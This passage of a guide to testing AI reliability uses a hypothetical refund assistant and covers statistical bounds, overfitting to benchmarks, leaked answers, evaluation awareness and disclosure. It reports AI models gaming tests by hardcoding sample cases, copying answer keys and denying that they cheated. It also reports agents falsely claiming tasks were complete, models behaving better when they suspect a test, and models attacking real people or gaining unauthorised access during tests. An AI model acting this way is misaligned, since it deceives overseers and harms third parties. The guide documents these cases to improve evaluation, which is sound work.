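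Another possible method is to extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix faults. In one program, failures fell from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000 as testers removed six faults. The trend suggested that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that an observer who has seen a system run for some time without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run as long again without failure. By this reasoning, after 30,000 clean refunds, the shop has only a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives the highest plausible failure rate and so allows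 for future failures.

For driving, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated three distances for self-driving cars:

| Claim about the cars' death rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| It is no higher than the human rate, if no deaths occur in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
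| An estimate within 20% of the true rate, if that is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | About 400 years |
| It is 20% lower than the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | About 500 years |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the death rate. Commercial fleets can now be much larger, and 2,500 cars could drive that far in six months at the same pace. But the public would share the roads with them during the test, and a major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than the reported human rate.

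AI systems that work only with text or software can be tested faster because many copies can handle simulated requests at once. The shop could perhaps run the 30 million trials its privacy limit requires, but it would still need 30 million suitably varied requests and a dependable automatic check for each result. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

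### Ways to need fewer trials

Evaluators can support a stronger claim than testing alone allows, but each method relies on an extra assumption.

The shop's engineers can start with evidence from before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 contribution to an engineers' mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. It proposes asking how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the shop's engineers are 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is one in 10 million, and think it is otherwise one in 10,000. After 30,000 requests without a failure, they should be about 99.4% sure of the lower rate. If the alternative is one in a million, the same test leaves them only 90.2% sure, because an assistant with either rate would probably pass.

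The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the engineers believed beforehand. A developer's past successes alone can't justify much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all ten of a developer's previous products met their targets, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a one-in-12 chance of failing to meet its target. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are often wrong.

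Stress tests deliberately expose a system to difficult conditions, such as fraudulent requests, corrupted records or failing tools. They are a good way to find faults, but estimating an everyday failure rate from them requires knowing how failures under stress relate to failures in ordinary use. Engineers often know this for a metal beam, which is safer under a lighter load. But software can fail on a particular combination of ordinary inputs, so passing a stress test may be little evidence that it will work reliably in ordinary use.

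Importance sampling also tests risky cases more often than they occur in real use, but corrects for the difference. It weights each result by the frequency of that type of case in real use divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose one in 1,000 real requests is fraudulent, but half of the test requests are. A failure on a fraudulent request then has a weight of 0.002, and a failure on an ordinary one about 2.

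If the assistant makes no wrong payments, the 3,000 fraudulent requests show that its failure rate on fraud is below one in 1,000, so fraud causes wrong payments on fewer than one in a million of all requests. But the 3,000 ordinary requests show only that its failure rate on ordinary requests is below one in 1,000, so the test can't support the shop's limit of one in 10,000. The method saves trials only if the evaluator has good reason to believe that nearly all failures come from the risky cases.

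Adding a second system to catch the first one's mistakes helps much less if the two tend to fail together. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million cases, but if a tenth of the cases where one fails also make the other fail, both will fail once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together.

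An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by testing the checker on the first system's actual mistakes. If the checker catches all of 300 such mistakes, it probably misses fewer than one in 100. But collecting 300 mistakes from an assistant that errs once in every 1,000 requests would take about 300,000 requests. Inventing mistakes is faster, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

A staged release gathers evidence from real use while limiting the damage. The shop might send the assistant 1% of requests, with a person approving each payment, and then increase its share. The assistant would take 300 days to handle 30,000 requests at 1%, and 30 days at 10%. This approach assumes that the shop will notice failures, can tolerate the early ones, and won't change the system in the meantime. It suits wrong payments better than privacy breaches, which the shop can't undo. Kalra and Paddock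 recommend similar pilot studies for driverless cars, with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

Failures in real use often come in clusters, so simple error bars can be too narrow here as well. Pan and colleagues examined how often cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, a trend that was close to statistically significant. But its monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after adjusting for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from zero.

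### When a few failures do most of the harm

A bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the harm that failures cause. Pan and colleagues warn that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are minor but a few are catastrophic. This makes average severity very hard to estimate from a test.

Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,010. A test that found 50 failures would have a 95% chance of finding only $10 ones, so the evaluator would probably underestimate the average cost by a factor of 100. The error bar wouldn't show the problem, because all 50 failures would have cost the same. This is another reason to set a separate limit for catastrophic failures, and to rely on restrictions such as payment caps when a test can't be large enough to show that the system meets that limit.

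### Wording the claim

A reliability claim should name the population of tasks it covers, the sample the evaluator tested, the bound on the failure rate and the confidence level. The shop might write:

> Version 3.2 of the assistant made no wrong payments on 30,000 different requests, which we chose at random from last month's typed requests in English. For requests like these, its wrong-payment rate is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

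If the evaluator ran tasks more than once, the claim should give the number of tasks and the number of runs. It should also state how the evaluator identified failures and when they ran the test. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each later change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and retesting the parts that change affects.

The 95% means that if the assistant's true failure rate were above the bound, a test this size would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a good result. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant meets the limit. That chance would also depend on what the shop believed beforehand. If the shop makes three such claims, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 15%.

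If the assistant also had no privacy breaches in this test, the shop could claim only that the breach rate is below one in 10,000. To meet its much stricter privacy limit, the shop would have to rely on restricting which records the assistant can open.

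## Checking that test results hold in real use

Even with a sound answer key and enough trials, a test can mislead the shop about how its refund assistant will treat customers. Four common causes are worth checking for, because none of them shows up in an error bar.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers optimise for the test | Scores drop sharply on new cases | Hidden or newly generated cases |
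| Answers leak | Logs show the agent finding answers, or scores are higher on older questions | Log searches, blocked websites, fresh questions |
| The system suspects a test | Behaviour changes when the prompt mentions testing | Realistic cases, and paired runs with and without the mention |
| Test conditions differ from use | Results differ between interfaces or types of customer | Tests of the finished product on a realistic mix of requests |

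### Optimising for the test

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A test score can overstate real performance without any cheating, as when a company tries many equally good variants and submits the one that happened to score highest to a leaderboard. If a developer tries 20 versions of the refund assistant on the same 50 sample requests, and each would handle 90% of requests correctly over the long run, the best score will be about 97% on average, but that version will average 90% on new requests. The gap grows if the developer then adjusts the assistant to fit the samples.

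Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured the gap for coding agents that build other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent has to build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent gets a written specification and two sample cases, and can submit drafts to see how they score on the samples. The evaluators then freeze the new agent and run it on six hidden cases, which also test parts of the specification that the samples leave out.

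Eleven of the 50 runs on these tasks ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases. The agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 runs, so a high score on the samples was no reason to expect a better agent. One of the eleven agents had the two sample cases written into its code.

Some of that gap comes from the wider coverage of the hidden cases. The comparison is cleaner in five other tasks, where the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, coding agents tried to improve an agent that already worked. Their changes raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. One modified agent looked for keywords in each request and followed ready-made instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the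 hidden ones.

These figures may not apply to the newest models, since the study's main comparison stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are also noisy, as when GPT-5.6 Sol built the same agent three times under the same conditions and the three versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. But the gap also appeared when Wang and colleagues repeated some of the builds, and when they gave the finished agents two and a half times as long to work on each case.

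More samples did not solve the problem. On two tasks, going from no samples to two raised hidden scores by about 30 points. Going from two to four left one score about the same and cut the other from 33.5 to 15.2, although each figure is an average of only three runs.

Hidden cases are the usual remedy, but they have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. Hidden cases also become less useful over time because a developer learns a little from every score, so the evaluator has to limit attempts and occasionally replace the cases. And when an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. Wang and colleagues have published their hidden cases so that others can check the results, but developers may train future coding agents on them.

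Another remedy is to generate new cases for each test. A program could vary the item, price and purchase date in a refund request and work out the correct payment from the shop's policy. These cases are easy to produce, and memorising old ones doesn't help much. But they vary only in the ways the programmer thought of, so a developer can optimise for the template. The shop might use generated cases to test sums and deadlines, and hidden requests from real customers to test everything else.

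### Leaked answers

An agent that can search the web may find a benchmark's answer key online. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that scores don't show.

On AssistantBench, a test of web research, researchers found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, or in a paper online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks. On τ-bench, the leak was in the software around the model, because an agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had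 paid for the runs, and had to discard the results.

The main log analysis covered only 1,634 of the 21,730 runs, on three benchmarks, so it would be wrong to divide the eight cases by 21,730 and call the rate negligible. Kapoor and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of the logs that the search had flagged, which shows how often the flags were right but not how many leaks the search missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may also miss some.

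Reading the log is a more reliable way to detect cheating than asking the agent. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

Logs also can't show whether a model saw the answers during training. To check, an evaluator can compare the model's scores on questions published before its training ended with its scores on similar, newer questions. To prevent or detect leaks during the test, the evaluator can block the pages that host the benchmark, search every log for its name and answers, and rerun tasks where the model's success looks suspicious, with the details changed. Blocking the whole web would be safer but would make a test of web research pointless.

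Log searches can also reveal harm that scores hide. Some agents in the same study booked flights with the wrong credit card.

### Suspecting a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

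A model can notice a test and carry on as usual, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of testing had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. As cheema also points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

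The size of the effect determines how much a test can show. Suppose the refund assistant completes 1,000 test runs without a serious failure, and in 960 of them it writes in its reasoning that this might be a test. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If suspicion makes it more careful, only the other 40 runs are good evidence about ordinary use, and they show only that the rate is below about 7%. Even those 40 are doubtful, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

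Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when told about a test by running the same task with and without a sentence that mentions testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and these figures come from one artificial task, so peralice calls the result tentative.

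In OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models made worse decisions in safety tests than when they faced similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A buyer therefore can't correct for awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

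More realistic tests should help, and the shop could build them from old customer requests and real tool outputs, including the irrelevant details that invented cases tend to lack. The evaluator also shouldn't dismiss misbehaviour in a test on the grounds that the system thought nothing was real. AISI investigated a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

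### Testing under the wrong conditions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. In all, 5.9% of answers had an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

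Anthropic objected to how the test was run, because part of it used the developer interface, which lets a program send questions to a model without going through the public website or app. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reported both positions.

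If the results were comparable, the interface can't explain most of Claude's errors. The best test would be to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publish both error rates. In 2024, researchers who tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces had already acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the public chatbots don't always give the same answers. Developer interfaces make it much easier to ask thousands of questions, so evaluators will probably keep using them, but they can check a random sample of the questions on the product people use.

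The mix of requests can also differ between the test and real use. Suppose the refund assistant fails 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests to return a gift. If gift returns make up 5% of the test, the assistant's overall failure rate will be about 2%. In the weeks after Christmas, gift returns might make up 30% of requests, and the same assistant would then fail 6.7% of the time. If the evaluator reports a failure rate for each type of request, the shop can recalculate the overall rate for any season.

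### Validation against the field

These problems all concern construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Its recommendations include defining the ability being tested, measuring only that ability, choosing representative tasks and analysing the errors. For example, if every difficult case in a refund test is also full of spelling mistakes, a low score could mean that the assistant doesn't know the policy or that it can't cope with typos.

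Careful design can make a test more valid, but the shop also needs to compare the test's prediction with results in real use. Suppose the test indicates a rate of at most one wrong payment per 10,000 requests, and the shop then finds nine in its first 30,000 real requests. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of nine or more would be about 0.4%. Either the test missed something or conditions have changed, and examining the nine cases should help the shop work out which.

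Checks can start with incident records, but these are incomplete. Customers complain when the assistant refuses a valid refund but seldom when it pays them too much. Even a company that searches its own logs can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. The search flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no further cases as serious.

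Sampled audits can catch failures that nobody reports. Each day the shop could check every case its software flags as suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. If the software flags 100 of 10,000 requests and a person finds one wrong payment in a sample of 300 others, the best estimate is that the software missed about 33 wrong payments that day. The true number could be from about one to 180, so the shop would need to continue the audit. Auditors should start from the payment records, not the assistant's own account. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents claimed in nine of 61 final reports that work was complete when the records contradicted this.

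The shop also has to retest after updates, including unannounced ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model without notice and kept the same name. Services that resell access to models could also use one name for versions compressed to different degrees. The shop could run the same 200 requests every week to detect a large change, and repeat the full test after any announced update. Published results can go out of date too. Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

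According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI has similarly begun to track how agents' decisions in safety tests differ from those in real use, to see how well the tests predict behaviour.

Figures from real use have a big advantage over benchmark scores because they come from work that people wanted done. But OpenAI did the measuring itself here, and any developer would welcome the finding that agents do better in real use than in tests. Someone outside the company should repeat the comparison.

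The choice of tasks also affects the results. Suppose the share of cases that the shop's assistant completes without help rises from 70% to 85% in six months. The rise understates the assistant's progress if staff gave it harder cases as it improved, and overstates it if they learned which cases to keep for themselves. An outside auditor could check a random sample of all cases, including some that staff chose not to hand over.

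Field measurement can't replace testing beforehand, because it finds failures only after they have affected someone. It is also slow to detect rare failures. Its main use is to show whether the shop can rely on the test when the next version arrives.

### What a report has to disclose

Other people can find these problems only if the evaluator describes the test properly. Two papers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without giving readers any way to find out why. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) began with this familiar problem and scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the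 models, and none fully identified the software environment. This was a pilot study of twelve papers, so the averages are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Omitting the harness is especially serious because evaluators don't test every model in every harness. The later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* data that Hardy and colleagues analysed contain 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, but many combinations are missing. A reader who sees only the model's name may credit the model for results that are due to the harness.

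For others to check a reliability claim, the report on the test should state:

- the task, the operating conditions and the failures that count, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them;
- the exact version of the model, its settings, instructions, tools and harness, and the interface used;
- where the cases came from, how closely they match real use, and whether the developer could have seen them;
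- how the evaluator decided what was correct, and how often the graders were wrong;
- the number of cases and runs, the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the uncertainty;
- every kind of failure and its severity, along with any runs the evaluator left out and why;
- what the evaluator looked for in the logs, and how many logs the search covered;
- the cost and the dates of the test;
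- who ran the test, who paid for it, and how many other versions they tried;
- any results from real use, and who collected them.

Some of this conflicts with keeping cases hidden or protecting customers' privacy, so an independent auditor may have to inspect part of it in confidence, as with a private answer key. The auditor should choose which cases and logs to open, because a developer could leave out unfavorable ones.
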